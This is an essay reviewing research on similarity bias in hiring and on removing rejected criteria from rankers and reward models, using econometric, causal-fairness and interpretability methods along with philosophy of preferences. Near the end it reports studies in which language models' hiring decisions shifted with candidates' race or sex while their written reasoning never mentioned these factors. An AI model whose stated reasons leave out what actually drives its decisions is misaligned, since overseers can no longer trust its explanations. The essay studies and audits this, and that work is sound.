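The Black–Hispanic results are the clearest. Lower variation, a sign that managers judged their own race more accurately, appeared in 97% of 10,000 random resamplings of the data. The advantage of same-race hires was also large near the bottom of the range, as one would expect if managers were avoiding bad hires. The white–Hispanic results suggest more accurate judgment, better working relationships or both, while the white–Black results don't favour any one cause.

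This evidence does not rule out a lower bar, because the three causes can offset each other and the test can identify at most two of them even when all three are present. Sales figures also could not show why a manager had set a lower bar. The data don't cover rejected applicants, so Benson and colleagues had to assume that managers of different races in the same store and department were choosing from similar pools. They studied race, not shared hobbies or careers.

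Their analysis of turnover suggests that firms can't justify hiring for fit just by showing that it keeps staff. All three causes predict that same-race hires will leave less often. A manager who sets a lower bar for hiring similar people may also set a lower bar for keeping them. If an interviewer at a bank favours fellow rowers and they stay longer, the same favouritism may explain why they stay.

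### Telling mistakes from tastes

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when someone's choices prove that they predict badly and don't merely want something unusual. Choices can prove this only if researchers assume that some specific characteristics matter to the decision-maker solely as predictors of the outcome, and also limit what the missing outcomes could have been, as in the example of the strict and lenient interviewers.

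Rambachan applied the method to bail judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose a bail judge may have a preference about race but uses criminal records only to predict whether defendants will return to court. Researchers then compare defendants of the same race. If 40% of those released with one kind of record fail to return, and at most 30% of those detained with another kind would have failed to return, the bail judge has ranked the two kinds of record wrongly. Neither a preference about race nor anything the bail judge noticed in the courtroom could explain this error.

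On this basis, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the bail judges made systematic prediction mistakes. According to Rambachan's 2022 draft, these judges' decisions responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

The method cannot show on its own whether an interviewer who sets a lower bar for similar candidates is making a mistake, because the answer depends on what researchers assume about similarity. If they allow that the interviewer may simply want similar colleagues, the lower bar never counts as a mistake. It can count as one only if they rule out that wish in advance and assume that the interviewer uses similarity only to predict performance. Rambachan's draft suggests basing such assumptions on earlier research or on social and legal rules, or reporting the results under several of them. A firm that wants to know what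 its own interviewers value has little choice but to ask them.

### Showing judges their own pattern

People seem to notice their biases more readily in an algorithm than in themselves. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants rated things such as Airbnb listings, then judged how far a bias had influenced a set of ratings. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. In the first, the researchers gave the hosts names suggesting they were Black or white. They later told participants about research on how a host's race can affect ratings. They then showed participants their own ratings, ratings by an algorithm trained on their choices, or their own ratings falsely labelled as an algorithm's or another person's.

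Participants saw more racial bias in ratings they thought came from an algorithm than in ratings they thought were their own, even when the algorithm's supposed ratings were actually theirs. They saw as much bias in the algorithm as in other people. For a reasonable criterion such as a listing's star rating, it made no difference whose ratings they thought they were assessing. The results were similar for age, gender and attractiveness.

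Morewedge's explanation, in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, is that people check their own decisions by asking whether they thought about race, and usually remember that they did not. With an algorithm, they can only look at the results. When participants could change the ratings in the last experiment, they were more likely to correct those they attributed to an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased.

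A firm could use this to find out which criteria its judges disavow. The judge in the running example, who says only skill counts, might be annoyed to see a system prefer similar candidates 69% of the time. But judges can see an influence without rejecting it. The researchers had told participants about the bias beforehand, and most people already know they should reject race and gender as criteria. A judge might reject "similarity bias" because of the word "bias" and still defend wanting colleagues who are easy to talk to.

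A judge could also reasonably hold an algorithm to a different standard, since the algorithm won't have to work with the new hire. A ranker also exaggerates the judge's behaviour, because it prefers the similar candidate every time when skill is equal. Someone who objects to that might accept a smaller advantage. The firm could therefore describe the pattern to the judge neutrally, at its true strength, and ask whether it should continue. Then it could reveal that the pattern came from the judge's own decisions and ask again. If the judge still rejects it, that is much better evidence of disavowal than a complaint about an algorithm.

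### Asking about cases and asking about criteria

People may also reject a criterion in general after using it in particular cases. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. The choices favoured women over men, the young over the old, and people of high social status over people of low status.

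Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the format gave people no way to say that these features should not count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. Some had to choose which group a car should save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

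Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made equal treatment attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option did not. In a second study by Bigman and Gray, the equal-treatment option said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

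Awad and colleagues also let users of their website adjust a slider for each feature after making 13 decisions. Each slider started near the preference that the site had inferred from the user's choices, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 585,000 people moved at least one. Their settings still clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. So the answer about age depends on how researchers ask about the criterion. Social status was the only feature where the sliders clearly contradicted the choices. Users had favoured high-status people in the scenarios, but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

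Status is the best-supported example here of a criterion that people use and then reject, because both ways of asking about criteria gave the same result.

The judge in the running example also has to pick someone, and when two candidates are equally skilled, may use a shared hobby to break the tie without thinking that hobbies should matter. A firm could let the judge draw lots instead. If the judge does so whenever skill is equal, similarity was perhaps only a tie-breaker. But the judge also picks the similar candidate 57% of the time when the other is half a unit more skilled, and tie-breaking doesn't explain those choices. The firm should offer lots there as well, since a judge who is hiding a preference, or is unaware of it, may draw lots only when the candidates differ in nothing but similarity.

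For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked people which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They then asked a new group to choose between imaginary patients who differed only in age, drinking habits and other health problems. The researchers estimated a weight for each type of patient from these choices and used the weights to break ties between equally large sets of transplants.

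This order excludes from the cases any feature that people reject, so their choices can't give it any weight. But it also prevents the researchers from discovering criteria that people use without mentioning. Interviewers asked in advance what should count would probably say "fit", and the firm would still need to see their choices to learn that they meant playing squash.

### When choices and reasons disagree

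Another approach collects people's choices and their reasons, then looks for conflicts between them. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used a Dutch municipality's survey on energy policy. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. A language-processing model identified the values in these explanations. A conflict could arise if someone supported a solar panel subsidy, which the researchers associate with sustainability, but wrote only about saving money.

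The researchers tried five ways of estimating what each person valued and compared the results with human evaluators' views. Estimates improved when the method gave people's written reasons priority over their choices wherever the two conflicted. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do.

Giving written reasons priority would be risky in hiring. Norton and colleagues found that people who favour a candidate often inflate the importance of whatever that candidate is good at. Their written reasons would be distorted in the same way. A good explanation could also have persuaded the human evaluators in the Dutch study even if it wasn't the real one.

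When judges' choices conflict with their stated reasons, it would be safer to ask them about it. Liscio and colleagues suggest contacting the people whose choices and reasons disagree most, since the model may be wrong about them or they may want to change their choices or their reasons. In their tests, this way of choosing whom to ask worked about as well as standard methods, but no better. It could still help a firm with an interviewer who writes "client skills" beside every rower's name. The firm could show the interviewer some rejected non-rowers with equally good client skills, and ask whether to change the verdicts or the stated reason.

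### Whether a considered answer is only a presentable one

All these methods give some weight to what people say after thinking, or when asked about a general rule. A sceptic could reply that having time to think, or being asked a general question, mainly helps people work out what sounds decent. Bigman and Gray note that people who act in ways that perpetuate inequality often say they believe in equality. On this view, the interviewer's quick choice of a fellow rower shows their real values, and their later support for equal treatment is only politeness.

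The objection is partly right. Support for equal treatment fell when that option also mentioned killing, which shows how easily stated answers can change. But a quick choice is no better evidence of what someone values. It may come from tiredness, being forced to choose or a mistaken belief about skill, and someone who regrets it isn't necessarily pretending. People can also sincerely hold a standard that they often fail to meet.

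A firm can check whether interviewers mean what they say by changing the consequences of their answers and who hears them. It might offer interviewers a binding rule that hides hobbies until they have scored the work samples. Interviewers can support the rule in a survey without giving anything up, but one who accepts it for their own team loses the chance to favour a fellow rower. The firm could make the offer privately to some interviewers and in front of colleagues to others. If support disappears in private, the public answers were probably for show. An interviewer might still refuse because the rule is a nuisance, so the firm should also offer an equally inconvenient rule that hides something irrelevant and compare how often interviewers refuse each one.

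Workplaces also differ in which criteria sound presentable. Most of the firms in Rivera's study expected interviewers to care about fit, so the answer that pleased an employer often favoured similar people. Priya, the consultant who thought fit should not count, used it because firms wanted her to. If her firm had asked her in front of a partner which criteria she stood by, she might well have included fit.

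## Keeping rejected criteria out of the learned model

Suppose the judge in the running example has seen the evidence and no longer wants similarity to count. The firm wants a ranker that scores candidates on skill, q, alone, but has to train it on years of verdicts based on q + 0.8s. Several methods can remove the 0.8s term, though most need data that ordinary hiring records lack, such as the interviewer's background or the later performance of people the firm turned down.

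### Fitting the weight, then removing it

If the firm deletes s before training, squash becomes a proxy for it and gets a weight of 0.40. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to avoid this. The firm fits the model with similarity included, which gives skill a weight of 1, similarity 0.8 and squash zero, and then scores new candidates with those weights but enters the same value of s for everyone, usually the average. If 30% of candidates resemble the judge, everyone gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order, so the firm can set similarity's weight to zero and rank candidates by q.

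*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) illustrates the method with 100 invented defendants, half Black and half white. 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. The model predicts who will fail to appear in court.

| How the model treats race | Weight on a criminal record | Average predicted risk, Black defendants | Average predicted risk, white defendants |
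|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 0.541 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Deletes it before fitting | 0.707 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fits it, then enters the average for everyone | 0.541 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Deleting race from the model's inputs increases the weight on a criminal record, which then stands in for race. Pope and Sydnor's method restores the original weight, but a gap of 27 points remains because more of the Black defendants have records. If biased policing produced some of those records, the predictions still reflect that bias.

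For that reason, Yang and Dobbie also suggest fitting the model on white defendants only and applying it to everyone. The firm could similarly train only on comparisons where both candidates resemble the judge or neither does. Similarity cancels out of those comparisons, so squash gets no weight. If 30% of candidates resemble the judge, 58% of random pairs would qualify.

Choosing one value of s to enter for everyone is harder when similarity changes how the judge reads other features. The Yale banker could tell which Yale degrees were hard. Suppose a judge like him gives a demanding degree 0.8 points when the candidate shares his background and 0.2 when the candidate doesn't. The degree is then worth 0.8 for everyone if the firm enters s = 1, 0.2 if it enters s = 0, and 0.38 if it enters the average, s = 0.3. The firm might well prefer 0.8, because the judge reached that figure when he knew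 what the degree involved.

The method fails if nobody recorded similarity. A résumé describes only the candidate, so the firm would also need to know the interviewer's background, and some of the common ground may have come up only in conversation. The firm could survey its interviewers and reconstruct s from old résumés, but errors in the reconstruction would cause the model to give weight to the proxy again. If the reconstructed value is right for 80% of similar candidates and 80% of dissimilar ones, a linear model still gives squash a weight of 0.29, and at 90% the weight is 0.18. The method also doesn't help when the only skill scores are the judge's own and already include the bonus.

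Where resemblance follows race, the law may also be an obstacle. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that US courts are likely to treat methods that use race to correct a model as "algorithmic affirmative action", and may forbid them. Yang and Dobbie think their methods should be lawful, since they use race only to ensure that otherwise identical people get the same prediction. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, also questions the idea that preventing bias against Black people in this way discriminates against white people. None of the eight criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed used race as an input, so their developers seem to have taken the cautious view.

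### Fair and unfair paths

People may reject one of the reasons a feature matters and accept another. Suppose that playing for a squash team makes people better at teamwork, which the judge values and would defend. Squash then affects the verdict in two ways:

```
squash ──→ teamwork ─────→ verdict
squash ──→ resemblance ──→ verdict
```

If squash players are 0.5 units better at teamwork and the judge gives teamwork a weight of 0.3, the upper path is worth 0.15. The lower path is worth 0.40, the weight squash gets as a proxy for resemblance, so squash is worth 0.55 in total.

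Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use diagrams like this to define a fair prediction. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the group, X is everything else on record and U stands for hidden background traits. To check a case, a researcher infers U from what is known about the person, changes A from a to a′, and recalculates everything that A influences.

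One of their examples is an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that uses only colour will overcharge them. If it fits a linear model to both colour and race, the weight on race cancels the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and the prediction depends only on aggression.

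Pope and Sydnor's second step would undo this correction. If the insurer entered the same race for everyone, colour would keep its full weight and the overcharge would return. Similarly, in hiring, suppose an interviewer adds 0.5 to the client-skills ratings of people like themselves. A model that predicts job performance from otherwise accurate ratings would learn a weight of −0.5 on similarity, and the firm should keep it. A weight on similarity should therefore be removed if similarity affects what the model predicts, as it does with the judge's verdicts, but kept if similarity distorts one of the inputs.

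Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the group. Applied to squash, it would remove the full 0.55, including the 0.15 that comes from teamwork. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, require only that the prediction stay the same when the trait changes along the unfair paths. If the resemblance path is unfair and the teamwork path is fair, squash keeps the 0.15.

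The firm cannot calculate which paths are fair. A firm that endorses hiring congenial colleagues could accept both paths and leave the weight at 0.55. Another might see squash as a sign of expensive schooling and reject both, because few children get the chance to learn teamwork that way. All these firms would have the same arrows and numbers but would label the paths differently.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) explicitly leave these labels to the modeller's judgement. They call a variable "resolving" if the sensitive trait influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory", and a proxy is any variable the modeller chooses to label as one. They discuss admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments, although they did slightly better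 than men within departments. Someone who thinks women chose their departments freely would label department choice as resolving, but someone who thinks the university steered women away from other departments would not.

A modeller also needs a default for paths that nobody has thought about. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, a path is unfair unless a resolving variable justifies it, while on the benevolent view it is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If a firm used the sceptical default, it would lose the interviewer's sensible but unstated objection to candidates who are rude to the receptionist. With the benevolent default, it would keep squash as a criterion until somebody identified it as a proxy.

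Sometimes an unfair influence affects a feature worth keeping. If interviewers rate the teamwork of people like themselves 0.4 too high, Chiappa and Gillam would subtract 0.4 from those ratings and leave the others unchanged. Two such candidates rated 3.1 and 2.9 would get 2.7 and 2.5, so they would stay in the same order. This preserves what the interviewer learned about each person, which the firm would lose if it threw the ratings out. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) instead estimates people's hidden traits only from variables already known to be fair, and trains the predictor on those traits.

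All these methods depend on having the right causal diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistical patterns in the data cannot, in general, show whether a predictor discriminates in their sense, because different diagrams can produce the same data. Missing variables are a problem too. If certain schools teach both squash and teamwork, and the records omit the school, the coefficient on squash in a simple regression will include the effect of what the school taught.

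The firm can randomly assign interviewers and so vary whether a candidate resembles the judge, whereas researchers who study race or sex cannot randomly assign those traits. Comparing the verdicts of interviewers who do and do not resemble comparable candidates would directly measure the effect of resemblance.

### Changing what future judges record

A firm that scores each criterion separately can sometimes find where the bias enters. Suppose interviewers score analysis, writing, drive and client skills, and the overall score is the average of the four. If a candidate's resemblance to the interviewer adds 1.6 points each to drive and client skills and nothing to the others, the average rises by 0.8. The firm couldn't tell from the average alone which scores were inflated. With separate scores, it could keep the interviewer's marks for analysis and writing, and have someone who has never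 met the candidate score drive and client skills from a work sample. The interviewer should enter each score before moving on to the next topic, since someone who has already decided to hire a fellow rower can choose all the scores to support that decision.

The firm should also fix the weight of each score in advance, the step that removed the bias in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment. But the rule itself can be biased. If former athletes on a committee decide that varsity sport is the best evidence of drive, every interviewer will consistently apply the athletes' preference.

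Balancing the panel removes the fixed bonus that pooled comparisons give to the majority's type. A firm whose past judges were 80% A-type and 20% B-type can imitate a balanced panel by counting each B-type judge's comparisons four times. This reduces precision, because 1,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. The firm also needs to know each judge's type, and it cannot balance a preference that all its judges share. Firms like those Rivera studied may have such preferences, because every interviewer had once passed the same kind of interview.

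### Training on how hires perform

Another option is to train the ranker to predict job performance instead of the judge's verdicts. If people similar to the judge perform no better than others, similarity should get no weight, even if nobody recorded who was similar. But the firm sees performance only for the people it hired, and the old bias determined who they were.

Suppose skill, q, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the firm hired everyone for whom q + 0.8s was above 1, where s is 1 for candidates similar to the interviewers and 0 for the rest. Dissimilar candidates needed a skill above 1, and those hired average 1.53. Similar candidates needed a skill above only 0.2, and those hired average 0.93. If the résumé gives no other sign of skill, a ranker trained on the performance of these hires will learn a bias against people like the interviewers, marking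 them down by 0.6 units even though the two groups of applicants were equally skilled.

This problem is smaller when judges are inconsistent. Cowgill argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) that an algorithm can correct a human bias only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Unless judges occasionally hire people they would normally reject, there is no record of how such people do. In Cowgill's field experiment on white-collar hiring, the candidates picked by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and those who joined were more productive. The gains came largely from unconventional candidates, such as those without referrals or a degree from an elite college.

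A firm can also gather this evidence on purpose. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman add a bonus to the scores of candidates about whom the firm knows little. For example, a firm might have hired 400 people from one background, with an average performance of 0.6, and nine from another, with an average of 0.4. If performance has a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors of these averages are 0.05 and 0.33. Adding one standard error to each average gives scores of 0.65 and 0.73, so the firm interviews the candidate from the less familiar background. If it hires 100 more people from that background and their average stays at 0.4, their score falls to 0.50 and the firm stops preferring them.

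Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on applications for professional jobs at a large US company. Their algorithm chose interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's own screening. A conventional algorithm also chose people who were more likely to be hired, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Success, however, meant getting through the company's interviews, so any favouritism by the interviewers was still part of the target.

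Performance data can bring back favouritism in the same way. If performance is measured by managers' ratings, and managers overrate people like themselves, the ranker will learn the managers' similarity weight instead of the interviewers'. Sales figures are safer, though managers can influence them too by deciding whom to help.

### Criteria that people can read and strike out

Chatbot developers often don't know which criteria their preference data contain, so they need a list of them before they can reject any. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) generate such a list with a language model. The model is shown pairs of answers with the annotators' choices and proposes principles that would explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the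 annotators' choices. The best predictors form a "constitution", which a language model can use to judge new pairs.

The method can recover criteria that the language model would not apply by default. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels on a set of human preferences, so that the worse answers counted as better. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. With a constitution extracted from just 65 pairs, it agreed 66% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution, so a developer who edits the constitution cannot assume that the model will follow it.

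Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution omits some information in the data, and that several constitutions may fit equally well. One might include "prefer candidates who play competitive sport" and another "prefer candidates with drive". Readers would probably reject the first principle and approve the second, though both could describe the same choices. The method also drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. If 5% of candidates row, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one rower and one non-rower, so a preference for rowers could be missing from the list but still present in the data. The language model also can't propose "resembles the judge" if it has no information about the judge.

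Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes the difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning after controlling for length.

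On average, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the explanations that annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33% for features picked at random. That is a good result for such a short list, but the third of the signal that the features miss could include a criterion that people would reject. The features may also only correlate with what the annotators cared about.

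Developers can use such a list to correct the data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the Chatbot Arena examples in which users had voted against refusing harmful requests, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% and its overall performance did not fall. Readers can recognise a refusal in the answer itself, but it would be much harder to relabel examples for similarity to a judge whose characteristics were not recorded.

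*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model out of readable features. In principle, a developer could then set the weight of a rejected feature to zero, much as Pope and Sydnor do. However, one of its features covers calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and a feature that broad could combine a criterion people endorse with one they reject.

Developers can also write the principles and have a language model judge answers by them, instead of inferring principles from past choices. This keeps out criteria that nobody would put in writing, such as the interviewer's liking for squash. But it also leaves out whatever experienced judges know and have never written down, and the model must still interpret principles that may be vague or contradict each other.

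### Editing the model's internal representations

A model may not follow a written principle in realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which candidates to interview, under four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or sex. One model's preference for Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

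The researchers then edited the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for gender. For each activation v, the edit is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 3 and 1 on this measure, every candidate gets 2. Pope and Sydnor's method does much the same with a recorded feature when it enters the average for everyone.

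The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts. After the edit, two of the four models scored less than half a point lower on a general knowledge test, and the other two scored 1.1 and 3.7 points lower. The researchers could edit only models whose internals they could access, and they compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

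Similarity to a judge would be harder to edit out than a fixed bonus for A-types, because it depends on two people. To remove a fixed bonus, the firm could collect texts about A-types and B-types and look for the direction that separates them. But a candidate may resemble one interviewer and not the next, so if the ranker's input identifies the interviewer, there may be no single direction to remove. Erasing squash from the model would also erase its legitimate connection with teamwork.

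### Checking for criteria the model does not mention

Even after one of these repairs, a firm can't rely on the model's explanations to show that the criterion is gone. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when they altered the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex as a factor.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated criteria in a model's decisions. They count a feature as an "unverbalized bias" if adding or removing it changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. This definition also roughly fits a human judge's unstated criteria. They stress that some of the criteria they found may be legitimate.

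In the audit, a language model first reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides on both. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. To check the method, they also gave one model secret biases, and the audit found 85% of them.

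In hiring, the effects were roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, but their outputs usually did not mention these preferences. One also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not require Spanish. Across all three tasks, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women and every unmentioned racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group.

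These models favour Black applicants over white ones, the reverse of the historical pattern, in which US employers called back Black applicants less often. The reason is unclear. Karvonen and Marks had found bias in the same direction, and it persisted after they removed diversity language from a company's description of itself. A firm that assumed its model had inherited the old prejudice, and added points for Black applicants to compensate, would have widened the gap.

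An audit that finds few biases can also mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases, partly because it often discussed candidates' race and sex openly, and the audit excludes any feature that a model regularly cites. The hiring test also covered only software engineering jobs. The audit can find only features that the first language model suggests, and that model is unlikely to suggest similarity between candidate and interviewer if the applications never describe the interviewer. An auditor looking for homophily would have to add a description of the interviewer, keep the résumé fixed, and check whether adding squash to the interviewer's hobbies changes the score.

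## Who decides which criteria count as endorsed

An audit can show that a shared hobby still raises a candidate's score, but somebody has to decide whether it should. If a criterion counts as endorsed when the judge would accept it on reflection, that decision is left to the judge. Philosophers, economists and lawmakers have proposed other standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same interviewer.

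Suppose a law partner works late and wants associates whose company she enjoys at 2 a.m. She mostly enjoys the company of people like her, so her verdicts have a similarity weight of 0.8. The firm has shown her this figure, along with evidence that associates who resemble her are no more skilled than others and leave just as soon. After thinking about it for a month, she says that hiring people one enjoys at 2 a.m. is perfectly reasonable and that the ranker should keep doing it.

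### The judge's own reflection

In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known account of what it means to endorse a desire, people have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have or act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. In a 1971 passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". A person Frankfurt calls a wanton may also have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which one he acts on.

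An interviewer who favours fellow rowers and wishes to stop is like the unwilling addict, and a system working for that interviewer should drop the bonus for rowing. The partner, by contrast, wants to act on the desire that moves her. Many interviewers are probably closer to the wanton, at least about hobbies, because they have never asked themselves whether hobbies should count. If a researcher asks, they may form a view on the spot, and the researcher will have helped create the endorsement the question was supposed to find.

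Other accounts set conditions on the reflection. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Counting only true preferences would remove a similarity weight that came from a factual mistake or a passing impulse. The partner's weight would probably remain, since she has seen the evidence and had time to calm down.

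But reflection can also reinforce a prejudice. Suppose the partner had said, after a month of equally careful thought, that she preferred to work late with people of her own religion. She might have every fact right, and her second-order desire would match her first-order one, perhaps because the same upbringing had shaped both. This kind of reflection tests whether someone's desires are consistent with each other and with the facts, but a consistent, well-informed person can still treat others unfairly.

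Harsanyi defends the appeal to true preferences with a principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for them. This principle supports the partner's claim to know what makes her nights bearable, but it lends much less support to her claim to decide who gets a job, because that decision also affects what is good for the applicants.

### Filtering preferences by content

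Harsanyi did not think that true preferences should always count. As a utilitarian, he wanted to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences, but he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when people had reflected on them carefully. He argued that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that sympathy for one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite.

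The partner passes this filter because she wishes nobody ill, while a colleague who disliked outsiders and wanted to keep them out would fail it. A bonus of 0.8 for similar candidates leads to exactly the same choices as a penalty of 0.8 for dissimilar ones, so the firm could not distinguish the two judges by their verdicts and would have to know their motives to apply the filter.

Passing the filter doesn't settle the matter in the partner's favour either. Harsanyi measures social welfare as the average of everyone's utility, where Uᵢ is how well things go by person i's own preferences:

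W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n.

The partner's pleasure in her colleagues is part of one term, and the other terms include the interests of the applicants she turns down and of the clients who might have had a better lawyer.

A common objection is that whoever designs a filter builds their own values into it. Almost everyone would exclude sadism, but people disagree about whether a liking for one's own kind is harmless. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's earlier proposal to respect only legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear test of which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but leaves it for another occasion.

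The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to answer the objection by finding reasons within people's own preferences for filtering some of them out, which he calls laundering preferences. Laundering excludes preferences from a decision, whereas rights mostly restrict its outcome. For example, setting the similarity weight to zero stops a preference from counting at all, while a rule that nobody may lose a job to a less skilled rival only blocks a result. Goodin favours laundering partly because he thinks counting a degrading preference is already disrespectful, even if a right then blocks the result.

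One of his grounds is a person's own preferences about their preferences, as with the unwilling addict. Another is a preference implied by the person's other goals. A driver who won't wear a seat belt usually has plans that depend on staying alive, and those plans are a reason to discount the refusal. Neither ground clearly applies to the partner, who stands by her preference and can pursue her other goals while acting on it.

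His idea of reciprocal forbearance, in which people may agree to give up a meddlesome preference if others give up theirs, is more likely to persuade the partner. Karen, the consultant who complained about a "quant guy" wanting only economists and mathematicians, might stop giving extra credit for history degrees if he stopped giving it for economics. The partner might accept a similar bargain, since her colleagues' favourites will sometimes end up on her cases. But if most of the other partners resemble her, they will favour the same people and she will gain little by agreeing. The bargain would most benefit the minority on the panel, who have the least to offer in return.

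Goodin's grounds still rely partly on outside values. He concedes that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason to let a weak preference about preferences overrule a strong ordinary one. Justifying overruling the strong one requires something like an appeal to self-respect. An interviewer who faintly wishes to be impartial but strongly enjoys hiring rowers would have to decide how much that wish matters.

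### Whether there is a settled preference to recover

Looking for a judge's true preferences assumes that the judge has some. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise that assumption in behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Economists in this field often treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and argue that it implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell.

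Suppose the partner gives similarity a weight of 0.8 after a long conversation with each candidate and 0.4 when she compares files. If she had a fixed underlying weight, one setting might measure it better than the other. But she may like some people more once she has met them, in which case she makes no mistake of fact or logic in either setting. Correcting her reasoning would then change neither weight, and a firm that picked one as her real preference would be making the choice for her.

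*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies by basing purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) We can then see that something is wrong with a judge who says only skill counts, knows that resemblance adds nothing to skill, and still favours similar candidates, without assuming an inner agent. This works for the judge in the running example, though it doesn't settle which of the three attitudes to give up. It doesn't apply to the partner, who never said that only skill counts.

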